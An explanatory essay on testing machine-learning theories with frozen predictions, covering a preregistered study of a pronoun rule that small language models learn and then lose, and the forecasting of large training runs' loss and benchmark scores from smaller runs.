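The model has 11.5 million weights and trains on ordinary web text. Li and Sreedhar give it the words "Sue cried because" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "she" or "he" as the next word. "He" is more common in the training text, so the model favours "she" only if it uses the name. They call this prompt a conflict item. In an agree item, such as "Tom cried because", the name and word frequency both favour "he".

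Accuracy on the conflict items reached 0.94 by step 925, then fell and was close to zero from about step 3,500 of 4,400. Accuracy on the agree items stayed at 1.00. Varma and colleagues made networks ungrok by shrinking the dataset, but here the text stayed the same and still contained evidence for the rule.

Li and Sreedhar hypothesize that the frequency of this evidence determines whether a rule survives. They count a piece of evidence whenever "she" appears within 16 tokens of a feminine cue such as a girl's name. If such evidence is rare, they expect the habit of writing "he" to displace the rule. Earlier work is consistent with this hypothesis. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained several copies of the language model BERT on text with different verb frequencies. BERT generally made verbs agree with their subjects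 but struggled to overcome strong habits from training.

There are at least four other explanations. The model might lose the whole sentence pattern, including the ability to choose a pronoun at all. The amount of unique text per weight might decide the outcome, or the optimizer settings might cause the collapse. The model might also forget particular names, such as Sue, while keeping the rule.

### What they fixed in advance

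Li and Sreedhar committed their predictions, test sentences and scoring code to a version-control repository before reading the data each prediction concerned. They recorded later changes as dated amendments.

A classifier with fixed thresholds labeled each accuracy curve. It smoothed the curve over three successive tests and took the average of the last tenth of the tests as the final value. A rule counted as having survived if this value was at least 0.8, and as displaced if accuracy once reached 0.8 but ended at 0.6 or below. A run whose accuracy still varied by 0.2 or more near the end counted as unstable, whatever its final value. The thresholds are judgment calls, but Li and Sreedhar fixed them early, so they couldn't change one later to save a prediction.

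They also set validity gates, which are conditions a measurement or experiment must meet before it can be used to score a prediction. One gate applies to the contrast margin, the average of $\ln p(\text{she}) - \ln p(\text{he})$ over prompts with feminine cues. A margin of 0.5 means that "she" is typically 1.6 times as probable as "he". If the margin never reaches 0.5 during a run, the run can't count toward any verdict about the margin. Another gate requires that training on an edited corpus leave the model's unrelated abilities intact.

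When a gate fails, the prediction is unscoreable and counts as neither a pass nor a failure, so a broken measurement can't produce a success. But gates can also hide failures, and the margin gate tends to exclude the runs in which the rule was weakest. Readers therefore need the number of unscoreable predictions as well as the number of failures.

Li and Sreedhar stated what result would falsify each of seven groups of predictions. They trained 18 more runs on the three reserved seeds and have not yet read the results. Their frozen code will score two further predictions on these runs, and will do so only once. A separate rule forbids adding seeds after reading a verdict, which stops researchers from repeating a disappointing experiment until it works.

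### Two corpora, three budgets, three seeds

The main grid has 18 runs on two corpora, TinyStories and web text. The evidence for the pronoun rule appears 1.67 times per thousand tokens in TinyStories, but the registered counter found too little of it in the web text to measure. The data budgets were 1.5 unique tokens per weight, 5 per weight, and the full corpus, which came to about 30 per weight for TinyStories and 40 for the web text.

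The rule survived in all nine TinyStories runs and in none of the nine web runs. All four predictions for the grid passed. The budget never changed whether the rule survived, which counts against the explanation based on unique text per weight. Li and Sreedhar had registered a version of that explanation for an earlier pilot, where it failed.

A TinyStories run with the web optimizer settings ended at 0.927, so those settings can't cause the collapse alone. They might still contribute to it on web text, and only a run on web text with the TinyStories settings could rule that out. The model trained on web text also failed test items that had a noun in place of the name, so it had not merely forgotten certain names.

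The evidence that the model hasn't lost the whole pattern is weaker than it looks. Li and Sreedhar rely on the perfect score on agree items, but a model that ignored names and always wrote "he" would get the same score. One of their baselines, which only counts pairs of neighbouring words, does this on web text, getting every agree item right and every conflict item wrong. The perfect score therefore rules out a general breakdown in choosing pronouns, but it doesn't show that the model still distinguishes girls' names from boys' names.

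The verdicts are also less clear-cut than the summary. Under the fixed classifier, only one of the nine web runs counts as displaced. Six were unstable and two never reached 0.8. Yet a later table lists all three full-corpus web runs as having "died", and its caption describes that column as displaced. One run at the middle budget ended at 0.770 and was still changing, so it is unclear whether it would have kept the rule. The held-out pronoun test has only 12 items, so a swing of three items is enough to make a run unstable. A separate set of 864 new test items, covering three kinds of rule, gave the same overall pattern.

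### Removing the evidence

The two corpora differ in much more than how often "she" follows a girl's name. TinyStories consists of simple stories generated by language models, while the web text covers many subjects in many styles. The models trained on them also differ in vocabulary and optimizer settings. Li and Sreedhar therefore edited TinyStories, changing "she" to "he" after girls' names at three rates, and trained new models on each version.

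With 43.7% of the pronouns changed, "she" and "he" were about equally common after girls' names. One of the three runs kept the rule, and none counted as displaced. With all the pronouns changed, all three runs lost the rule. The average margin fell from +3.68 to −2.99, so "she" went from about 40 times as probable as "he" to a twentieth as probable. Changing 64.5% gave a margin in between, but two of the three models also lost an unrelated rule, so under the gate the predictions for that rate could not be scored.

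The four margins, including the one for the unedited text, are in perfect order. Li and Sreedhar point out that chance would produce this order 1 time in 24. Without the unscoreable rate, the probability would be 1 in 6.

They then tested the choice between "a" and "an" by changing "an" to "a" before words that begin with a vowel. The original text has 485,862 examples that follow the rule and 20,731 that break it.

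| "An" changed to "a" | Examples that still follow the rule | Final accuracy, three seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 48% | 0.76, 0.69, 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 66.7% | 32% | 0.66, 0.37, 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 24% | 0.28, 0.13, 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.25, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00 |

Almost any theory of learning predicts that a model will write "an" less often after training on text with fewer examples of it. The perfect order of the six averages therefore does little to distinguish between theories, even though it would occur by chance only 1 time in 720. Only the articles changed, so the result doesn't depend on comparing two different corpora. Accuracy on unrelated rules stayed within 0.05 of its original level.

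The table also casts doubt on a sharp survival boundary. Accuracy falls fairly steadily with the share in the second column, which is calculated from the published counts. If a model always chose the more common form, its accuracy would drop from near 1 to near 0 as the share fell below 50%, but these models still averaged 0.49 when only 32% of the examples followed the rule.

Each edit also removes an example of the rule and adds a counterexample. Li and Sreedhar note that in earlier studies, which only removed a construction from the training text, models still learned it from related sentences. The experiments therefore show that contradictory evidence can destroy a rule, but they don't show that making supporting evidence rare is enough.

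### Adding evidence did not save the rule

For the reverse experiment, Li and Sreedhar added documents to the web corpus in which "she" follows girls' names and "he" follows boys' names. They call this restoration, but each run started from random weights, so the experiment tested whether more evidence would keep a new model from losing the rule. It did not test whether a model that had already lost the rule could relearn it.

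They added evidence for the rule at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 3 times its frequency in TinyStories. If survival depends on frequency, the rule should have survived at the two highest doses. No run both kept the rule and passed the agree control, so the condition for falsification was met. One seed ended with 11 of 12 conflict items right, but it failed the control because it wrote "she" indiscriminately. The average margin was slightly positive at a dose of 1 (+0.16) and negative at a dose of 3 (−0.28).

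Perhaps the evidence came too late, since about 36% of it arrived after the usual point of collapse. After seeing the first results, Li and Sreedhar registered an amendment and trained six more models. Three received the whole dose in the first 2,400 steps, and three received it after step 2,800. None of the six kept the rule. One model in the early group answered every conflict item correctly while it was receiving the evidence, but lost the rule once the evidence stopped.

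They conclude that rules are easy to destroy and hard to restore. That may be true, but the two experiments differed in which names they used. In the removal experiment they edited sentences containing the test names. In the restoration experiment they added sentences with other names, so that a model couldn't pass by memorizing the added sentences. Only 2 of the 24 added names were single tokens in the web vocabulary, which may have made it harder for the rule to spread to the test names. A fairer comparison would remove evidence for one set of names and test the model on another.

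According to the paper's abstract, even 450 times the sustaining level of evidence failed. Li and Sreedhar calculated this figure after seeing the results, by dividing the ratio of "she" to "he" after the added names (3,565) by the ratio after the test names in TinyStories (7.9). Measured by frequency instead, that dose equaled the TinyStories level.

Adding evidence has improved accuracy in another study. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a model with 124 million weights and replaced 1% of its text with documents that illustrated one grammatical construction. Accuracy rose on eight of the nine constructions they tried. It rose from 37.2% to 78.9% on a construction involving reflexive words such as "himself", even though performance on this construction improves early in training and then gets worse with ordinary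 web text. About 30 example sentences were enough to reach 72.3%. Their model was larger, and they didn't keep the added words separate from the test words, so their results don't contradict Li and Sreedhar's. But the results make it unlikely that small models are generally unable to keep a rule when researchers add evidence for it.

### Larger models keep the rule

Li and Sreedhar also tested saved checkpoints of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and of OLMo, a model with about a billion. The rule appeared early in all of them and later collapsed in the smallest ones. They had predicted that smaller models would lose more of it, and the rank correlation was 0.894, where 1 would mean a perfect match with the predicted order. With five models, this value would result if three tied and the other two were in the predicted order, which fits their report that models with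 410 million or more weights did not collapse. If exactly two of five models lose the rule, the probability that they are the two smallest, in the predicted order, is 1 in 20 by chance.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found a similar loss in the smallest Pythia model, which learned to continue repeated sequences and then partly lost this ability. The score for the attention pattern behind this ability fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

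These results confirm that the phenomenon isn't limited to one tiny model, but they pose a problem for the frequency hypothesis. All the Pythia models trained on the Pile, so the evidence for the rule was equally frequent for each, yet the rule survived in some and not in others. At most, then, frequency determines whether a rule survives among models of similar size. The smaller models also had more text per weight, so text per weight could again explain the difference, even though the grid seemed to rule it out.

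### The full score

| Group of predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable | Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on data budgets | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Main grid | 4 | 0 | 0 | Did not fire |
| Public checkpoints | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Location of the survival boundary | 0 | 2 | 0 | Did not fire |
| Mechanism | 3 | 1 | 2 | Fired |
| Adding evidence | 3 | 3 | 2 | Fired |
| Removing evidence | 3 | 0 | 2 | Did not fire |
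| Timing of added evidence | 1 | 1 | 2 | Did not fire |
| "A" and "an" | 3 | 2 | 0 | None |
| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 | Did not fire |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 | 2 of 7 fired |

The 22 predictions counted as passes were about 65% of those scored and 52% of the full set. That count includes one clause of a prediction whose main clause failed. Two falsifiers fired, one because added evidence did not save the rule, and the other because the web run that ended at 0.770 broke a prediction that every web run would finish with the habit ahead of the rule. The falsifier for timing could not have fired because it depended on a gate that failed.

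Some predictions were much more likely to fail than others, so the percentage doesn't measure how likely the hypothesis is to be true. The prediction that the rule would survive in every TinyStories run but not on the full web corpus could easily have failed. Li and Sreedhar also predicted that the margin would cross zero when accuracy collapsed, and it did so within 100 steps in both runs they could score. But the margin and the accuracy both compare "she" with "he" after feminine cues, so they were almost certain to move together. Two more passes were predictions that a tiny dose and a late dose would not save the rule, and these were bound to pass because no dose saved it.

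Some failures were narrow or harmless. One prediction about Pythia missed by 0.008. Another was that the control for "a" and "an" would break down at the highest dose, but it stayed valid throughout, which made the results easier to interpret. The failed predictions about the survival boundary matter much more because they concern the hypothesis itself.

Varma and colleagues published no such ledger for their predictions about grokking. Without one, a reader of *Natural Ungrokking* might have seen only the 22 successes, and the case would have looked much stronger. But the ledger did not fix every choice in advance. Li and Sreedhar chose the tolerance of 0.05 for unrelated rules only when they began scoring the results, though before they computed the verdicts.

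They also kept the record themselves. Releasing the repository lets outsiders compare each prediction with its verdict, but its dates come from the owners' computers. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* describes its timestamps and file fingerprints as local records, not a third-party registry. A fingerprint can show that a file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was made, but not when it was made.

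The work received only light outside review. Li and Sreedhar presented it at FDGM, a 2026 workshop on the foundations of generative models that does not publish official proceedings. Submissions closed on 8 May, and decisions were due a week later. The full ledger is in an appendix, which did not count toward the page limit. Replication would be a better check and would take little computing, since all the training took about 36 hours on a single graphics processor.

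### What a numerical boundary would need

Li and Sreedhar tried to explain which rules survive with a support ratio:

$$\frac{\text{examples that support the rule} + 1}{\text{examples that support the competing habit} + 1}$$

They predicted only rankings. Rules with higher ratios should do better on web text, and the two gender rules, which collapsed on web text, should have the lowest ratios. Both predictions failed. The gender rules had a ratio of 6.94, higher than the "a"/"an" rule at 2.50 and a negation rule at 4.85.

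The counter was faulty because it recognized only names that are single tokens, and it found no girls' names in the web vocabulary. Afterwards, a simpler count of neighbouring words gave ratios of 0.46 and 0.50 for the gender rules and more than 1 for every other rule. That suggests a boundary at 1, where support and opposition are equal, and Li and Sreedhar plan to test this on the reserved seeds. But those runs use the same corpora and settings, so the ratios will be the same, and the runs can show only whether the model loses the same rules again. To distinguish a boundary at 1 from one at 0.6, researchers need new texts with ratios between those values and a counter they have already checked on known examples.

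The Tolerance Principle, a theory of how children learn grammar, provides a formula with no adjustable parameters. It says that a learner generalizes a rule over $N$ different items only if there are at most $N/\ln N$ exceptions. For 16 items the limit is 5.77, and infants in one study learned a rule with 5 exceptions but not with 6. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, tested the principle on small language models, using made-up sentences and strings of digits. The models often learned rules with more exceptions than the limit. Accuracy fell gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant drop at the predicted point. The experiment could clearly show that the formula was wrong for these models because the formula gives a specific limit.

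The Pythia results suggest that a formula should include model size. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied how well models memorize biographies mixed into web text. A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 20% of the text, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. It began to learn them when their share was above roughly 30%.

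Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. Suppose the loss on web text falls as $M^{-\alpha}$, where $M$ is the model's capacity. One more unit of capacity then lowers that loss by an amount proportional to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Spent on the biographies, the same unit brings a gain roughly proportional to their share of the text, $r$. When $r$ is small, the biographies become worth learning at about

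$$r_{\text{crit}} \propto M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the critical share is about 20 times smaller for a model ten times larger. Researchers can measure $\alpha$ on web text alone, calibrate the remaining constant on one model size, and predict the critical share for the next size. Their experiments with synthetic biographies and facts from Wikipedia supported a power law. The theory concerns memorizing facts, so someone would have to derive a version for a rule that competes with a habit.

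If accuracy falls gradually, the prediction also needs a definition of the boundary, such as the ratio at which average accuracy crosses 0.5. In the "a"/"an" experiment, that ratio is near 0.47. Researchers could fix this value and use it to predict the crossing for another rule in a new corpus, at the same model size. They might count the prediction as false if the crossing is below 0.3 or above 0.7, after checking that differences between seeds are smaller than that margin.

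Howe used a calibrated interval like this to predict when small models would learn to continue repeated sequences. The rule, fitted on earlier runs, was that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after an early sign inside the network. After it was frozen, the rule held in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap, so the rule failed. A replacement rule, that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the early sign, held in five new runs at another learning rate. A frozen survival boundary would also need testing with new learning rates and model sizes as well as new seeds.

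## Forecasting a large training run from small ones

A laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so its engineers can't improve the settings by trying again. They train a series of much smaller models, fit a curve to the final losses and use it to predict the loss that the large model should reach. The curve has fitted constants, as the two-constant law for grokking does, but if the engineers freeze them before the large run, that run is a held-out test. The prediction is also a long extrapolation, because the large run may use thousands of times as much computation as any run in the fit.

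### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early example. OpenAI fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $c$ is the irreducible loss, and $b$ is negative, so that the rest of the loss shrinks as $C$ grows. All three constants came from smaller models trained by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any of its partial results. The forecast was for the loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

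OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate and plots GPT-4's loss on the fitted curve, but doesn't give a number for the error. It also withholds the model's size, training compute and data, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

A separate forecast covered HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that pass a problem's tests, and OpenAI found that its logarithm, averaged over problems, roughly follows a power law:

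$$-\text{average of } \ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Suppose this average is 2 for a small model and $k$ is 0.1. With 1,000 times the compute, the average falls to 1, and the typical pass rate rises from 14% to 37%.

OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI doesn't explain the miss. One possible reason is that this formula, unlike the one for loss, has no constant term, so its predicted pass rate can rise to 100%. If a few problems had unclear instructions or faulty tests, the actual pass rate would level off below 100%, and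 the easiest group would show this first because its pass rate is closest to that limit.

The method also works only if every model in the fit solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It can therefore forecast how an ability will grow once small models have a little of it, but not when an ability they lack will appear.

Some trends even reverse. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads how a bet turned out and has to judge whether the bet was sensible given its odds. Among smaller models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did much better. Extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong direction, and OpenAI gives the task as an example of what remains hard to predict.

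### Two curves that fit the same small runs

A good fit to small runs doesn't show which curve to extend, as an invented example makes clear. Let the smallest run use one unit of compute and the largest of the small runs use 100. Curve A has an irreducible loss and curve B has none:

$$L_A = 1.5 + 1.5\,C^{-0.1}, \qquad L_B = 2.99\,C^{-0.044}$$

| Compute | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
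| 10 | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| 100 (largest small run) | 2.45 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 2.21 |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 1.99 |
| 100,000 | 1.97 | 1.80 |

The curves differ by about 0.01 over the small runs, and a change of seed could easily shift the loss by that much. At 1,000 times the compute of the largest small run, they differ by 0.17, so a single run at that scale would be enough to reject one of them.

OpenAI's three-constant formula includes curves like B as the special case $c = 0$, but these small runs barely constrain $c$. A forecast made by fitting the formula to them should be a range that includes both 1.80 and 1.97. If a researcher instead fixed $c$ at 1.5 and the loss came out at 1.80, that forecast would have failed, but the general formula could still fit the result with a smaller $c$. The researcher therefore needs to say beforehand whether a miss would count against the formula or only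 against its constants.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares rival curve shapes in this way. It fits each shape to the smaller runs in a collection, then compares the predictions with held-out runs that used the most compute or, in a separate test, the most data. The comparison covers four new sets of experiments and five published collections of language-model runs, including Chinchilla and Farseer.

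This test is much harder to pass than fitting all the points closely, but the published runs already existed when the researchers made the comparison. A theorist could keep trying curve shapes until one extrapolated well, which is impossible when the large run hasn't happened yet.

### Forecasts posted before the run

Marin, a project at Open Athena, develops language models in public and posts loss forecasts in advance. Its Delphi models were all trained by one recipe, with budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The largest has 25 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a registered forecast based on 300 times less compute came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss.

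Marin then trained a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the weights. The model had 129 billion weights, 16 billion of them active for any one token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team preregistered a forecast of 2.252 for the loss, and that the final loss was lower. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the result within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

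| Forecast | Result | Published error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on OpenAI's code | On the fitted curve | None |
| GPT-4, HumanEval in six groups | Close in five, worse than forecast in the easiest | None |
| Delphi, 25 billion weights, final loss | Close to forecast | Within 0.2% |
| Marin mixture of experts, loss of 2.252 | Lower than forecast | Within 1% |

A loss below the forecast still counts as an error when testing the curve, even though it is good news for an engineer. An error of 1% is also larger than it sounds, because on curve A, at the bottom of the earlier table, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 50% more compute. Lowering it by 0.2% takes about 9% more. Forecasters could make their errors easier to judge by also reporting them as the equivalent change in compute.

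In August 2026 Marin began training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, the run requires about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, 25 times the compute of the 129-billion-weight run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark for language models, at the end of pretraining. On 3 September, Hall wrote that the run was "lining up with our predictions". Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) reports that pretraining finished on 5 November.

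Agreement partway through a run is weaker evidence than agreement at the end. A forecast that uses the early part of a run is a different kind of test from one based on smaller runs. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, for example, fits curves to the first part of a run and predicts the loss at its end. The model size, data and learning rate are the same in the fit and the test, so an accurate prediction shows nothing about what happens when the model grows.

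### From loss to benchmark scores

A forecast of a model's pretraining loss can be correct without predicting what the model will be able to do. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexities, which are another way of expressing their pretraining losses. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities despite being almost three years apart. He attributes most of the progress between them to training after pretraining, which a forecast of pretraining loss doesn't cover.

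Biderman and colleagues cite papers by Held and colleagues (2026) and Chen and colleagues (2025) as evidence that prediction now extends to some benchmarks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), citing work by Chen and colleagues, describes the usual method as having two stages. Researchers first use compute to predict a smooth quantity, such as the average log-probability of the correct answer, and then convert it into accuracy with a second fitted curve. The paper instead proposes a single curve from compute to accuracy, which avoids passing errors from one fit to the next.

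Held is also the lead author of the Delphi work, which uses two stages to forecast scores on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), HumanEval and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Delphi models trained with less than about $10^{21}$ operations score close to chance on these benchmarks, even while the probabilities they assign to correct answers steadily improve. Marin therefore fits the first curve to those probabilities. It fits the second, an S-shaped curve relating probability to accuracy, to other people's models, so the forecast also assumes that the same relationship holds for Delphi models.

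This assumption can fail on multiple-choice questions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the three wrong ones 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right answer 0.40 but one wrong answer 0.45, so it answers incorrectly despite giving the right answer a higher probability than the small model did. To forecast accuracy, a researcher also has to predict how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong answers.

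Such forecasts often fail. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Lourie and colleagues found in 2025 that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark tasks extrapolate reliably. Researchers have since tried at least two remedies.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) studies benchmarks on which small models score zero. It gives the models varying amounts of outside help, so that even the small ones get some questions right, and expresses accuracy as a function of help and model size. In one test, it fits this function to the three smallest models and predicts the accuracy of the larger ones.

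*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how a model's accuracy curve will continue. It doesn't use a fixed formula, because accuracy improves with scale on some tasks but levels off or falls on others. On 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99%, against 3.56% for logistic curves. Prediction improved without an explanation, since nobody can tell from the network why accuracy levels off on one task and falls on another.

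### What a correct forecast shows

A correct forecast of loss supports two claims together: that the curve keeps its shape between the small runs and the large one, and that the training recipe works equally well at both scales. The recipe can't keep every setting constant, because larger models need different ones. Marin set the learning rate for its 535-billion-weight run with a separate fitted formula, in which the rate is inversely proportional to the number of tokens to the power 0.346 and to the model's width to the power 0.345. With ten times the tokens and everything else unchanged, the formula lowers the learning rate by a factor of 2.2. If the formula worked less well for very large models, the loss would be higher than forecast even if the curve for well-tuned models were exactly right.

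The Bayes factor depends on what the forecast is compared with. In the invented example, someone who had no curve would expect the large model's loss to be between 1.5 and 2.45. If the frozen forecast has a standard error of 0.01 and the result matches it exactly, the earlier formula $W/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$ gives a factor of 38 in the forecast's favour. The result would also count heavily against curve B. Delphi's error of 0.2% is small enough for this kind of test, since curves A and B already differ by nearly 7% at 300 times the compute.

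If engineers fit the exponent to small runs, supporters of rival theories of scaling exponents would all make the same forecast for the large run. The factor between any two of these explanations of the curve is therefore 1. A successful forecast could favor one theory over another only if their supporters had each derived an exponent from their theory before the fit.

### How a failed forecast can be excused

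OpenAI writes that power laws should describe the final loss of "properly-trained" models. The condition is sensible, but it means that someone can always blame a high loss on the training. Biderman and colleagues note that laboratories use forecasts to flag problems early in a run, which gives them a practical reason to do so. Engineers will often be right to look for a bug when the loss is too high, but if they treat every missed forecast as a sign of a bug, they are not testing the power law.

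Such repairs can also make the forecast come true. If engineers intervene only when the loss rises above the forecast, they push the result towards the predicted value. Marin's retrospective on an earlier model, with 32 billion weights, describes a policy of starting the run, measuring heavily and making changes along the way. The team had to intervene when the loss became unstable between about steps 70,000 and 80,000. This policy may well be the best way to get a good model, but the run's final loss would be a poor test of a forecast made for the original recipe.

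The 535-billion-weight run also changed during training. Dial's chart of its training loss marks a new method of dividing the experts among processors, an update to the data mix, a second phase of that mix and two increases in context length. A forecast can allow for changes the team has already planned. For unplanned changes, it matters whether the team decided on them before or after comparing the loss with the prediction.

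A change of architecture can shift the whole scaling curve. Hall reports that Marin's mixture of experts was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the dense Delphi recipe, so constants fitted to one recipe would have forecast the other badly. Changing the data has a similar effect. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) points out that a standard scaling law applies only to the training distribution it was fitted on, and studies how to predict the loss on one distribution from the loss on another. A team that fitted and froze such a conversion before the run could use it to adjust its forecast after a change of data.

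Losses per token aren't directly comparable between models with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, because their tokens may average different amounts of text. Suppose one tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and a model using it has a loss of 2.0 per token. Another tokenizer averages 5 bytes, and a model using it has a loss of 2.4. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per byte, 0.48 compared with 0.50. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's perplexity chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* compares models in bits per byte, which accounts for different token lengths.

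A forecaster can rule out most of these excuses with commitments made before the run:

| Possible excuse | Commitment that rules it out |
|---|---|
| "The model wasn't properly trained" | List the faults that would void the forecast, such as a hardware error, and how to detect each without looking at the gap between loss and forecast |
| "We changed the recipe" | Publish the code and settings, including every planned change and its date |
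| "We changed the data" | Fix the training mix and a separate test text |
| "We changed the tokenizer" | State the forecast in bits per byte |
| "That was the wrong checkpoint" | Name the step at which to measure the loss, for example before any increase in context length |
| "It was close enough" | Give an interval and say that a result outside it is a miss |

A team can't list in advance everything that can go wrong in a run lasting months. If it has to make an unplanned change, it can retrain the small models with the same change, fit the curve again and post a new forecast before the large run ends, since the small runs take relatively little compute. The original forecast should stay on record, marked as unscoreable. Otherwise a team could replace each forecast that was about to fail and count only the last one.

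## How to build such a test, and where choices remain

Forecasts of large training runs depend on fitted constants, though the best have a public date. The theories of gradient descent and of scaling exponents need no fitted constants but have no public date. The table compares all six cases.

| Case | Inputs | Fitted constants | Rivals | Date of the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
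| Stability threshold | Learning rate, loss function, weights | None | Gradient flow, with or without a penalty | Threshold long before the runs; path theories after people had seen the hovering | Gradient flow fails; the newer flows remain close rivals |
| Causes of grokking | Dataset size, weight decay | None, but it predicts only directions | Representation learning, random walk and others | No public record | Counts against two rivals; most make no prediction |
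| Length of the grokking delay | Learning rate, weight decay, norm at memorization | Two, frozen after ten runs | Other processes that wait for decay | After the calibration runs | Mean error of 17.7%, but rivals share the scaling |
| Scaling exponents | Two measured statistics of the text | None in the slope | A universal exponent of 1/3 | No public record | Agrees on two small collections of text; rival not excluded |
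| Survival of a pronoun rule | Frequency of the evidence | None, but it predicts mostly directions | Text per weight, optimizer settings and others | Before reading the data | 22 passes, 12 failures, 8 unscoreable |
| Loss of a large run | Compute and losses of smaller runs | All constants of the curve, then frozen | Other curve shapes | Before or during the large run | Errors of 0.2% to 1% where published |

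None of the rows has all three of these: a derived number, a public date for it, and a rival that the result excludes. A single test could have all three, and most of the extra work comes before training starts.

### Planning the test

A researcher should begin by writing down what each rival hypothesis predicts for the planned experiment. If a hypothesis makes no prediction, the researcher should record that too, because inventing one after seeing the result is tempting. Ideally, the supporters of each rival do this themselves. Rohin Shah had to decide what the rivals of the circuit efficiency hypothesis predicted when he already knew the results.

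The researcher next lists every quantity in the prediction and its source. The list should also include the analyst's choices, such as the accuracy that counts as generalizing and the step at which training stops. For each measured input, the list should include which runs were used and which part of each run. If a quantity can only come from the result being predicted, the researcher has to calibrate it on other runs or do without it.

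The researcher can then calculate the rival hypotheses' predictions for many settings and look for a setting where the predictions are far apart. This takes almost no compute and saves training runs. Suppose the step at which a network groks varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 374 steps. If two hypotheses' predictions differ by 300 steps, the calculation below shows that it takes about 13 seeds to tell them apart. If they differ by 1,500 steps at another learning rate, a single run is enough. But an extreme setting can violate an assumption that all the hypotheses share, as when strong weight decay stops a network from learning at all.

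After choosing the condition, the researcher sets a tolerance, which is the largest error that still counts as agreement, and calculates how many random seeds are needed to detect a larger error. The tolerance should reflect the theory's known approximations and how far its prediction is from that of the nearest rival theory. It determines which results would falsify the theory. The plan should also define when the experiment is inconclusive, for example if too few runs memorize their training data.

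The researcher first runs the whole analysis on made-up data, once with the hypothesis true and once with it false. If both runs lead to the same conclusion, the experiment can't test the hypothesis. The researcher then registers the predictions with the analysis code, sets aside some seeds or settings that nobody examines until the code is final, and publishes every outcome, including failed predictions and those that couldn't be scored.

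### How many seeds

In the weight-decay sweep by Truong and colleagues, the ten runs with a decay of 1 grokked at step 2,100 on average, with a standard deviation of 374. Suppose a theory predicts 2,100 for such runs, and a researcher wants to detect a true average that is 10%, or 210 steps, away from it. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power.

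The average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $374/\sqrt{n}$. To limit false alarms to 5%, the researcher rejects the prediction only if the average lands more than 1.96 standard errors away. For 80% of results to land beyond that point, the true average has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. So

$$210 = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{374}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = \left(\frac{2.80 \times 374}{210}\right)^2 \approx 25$$

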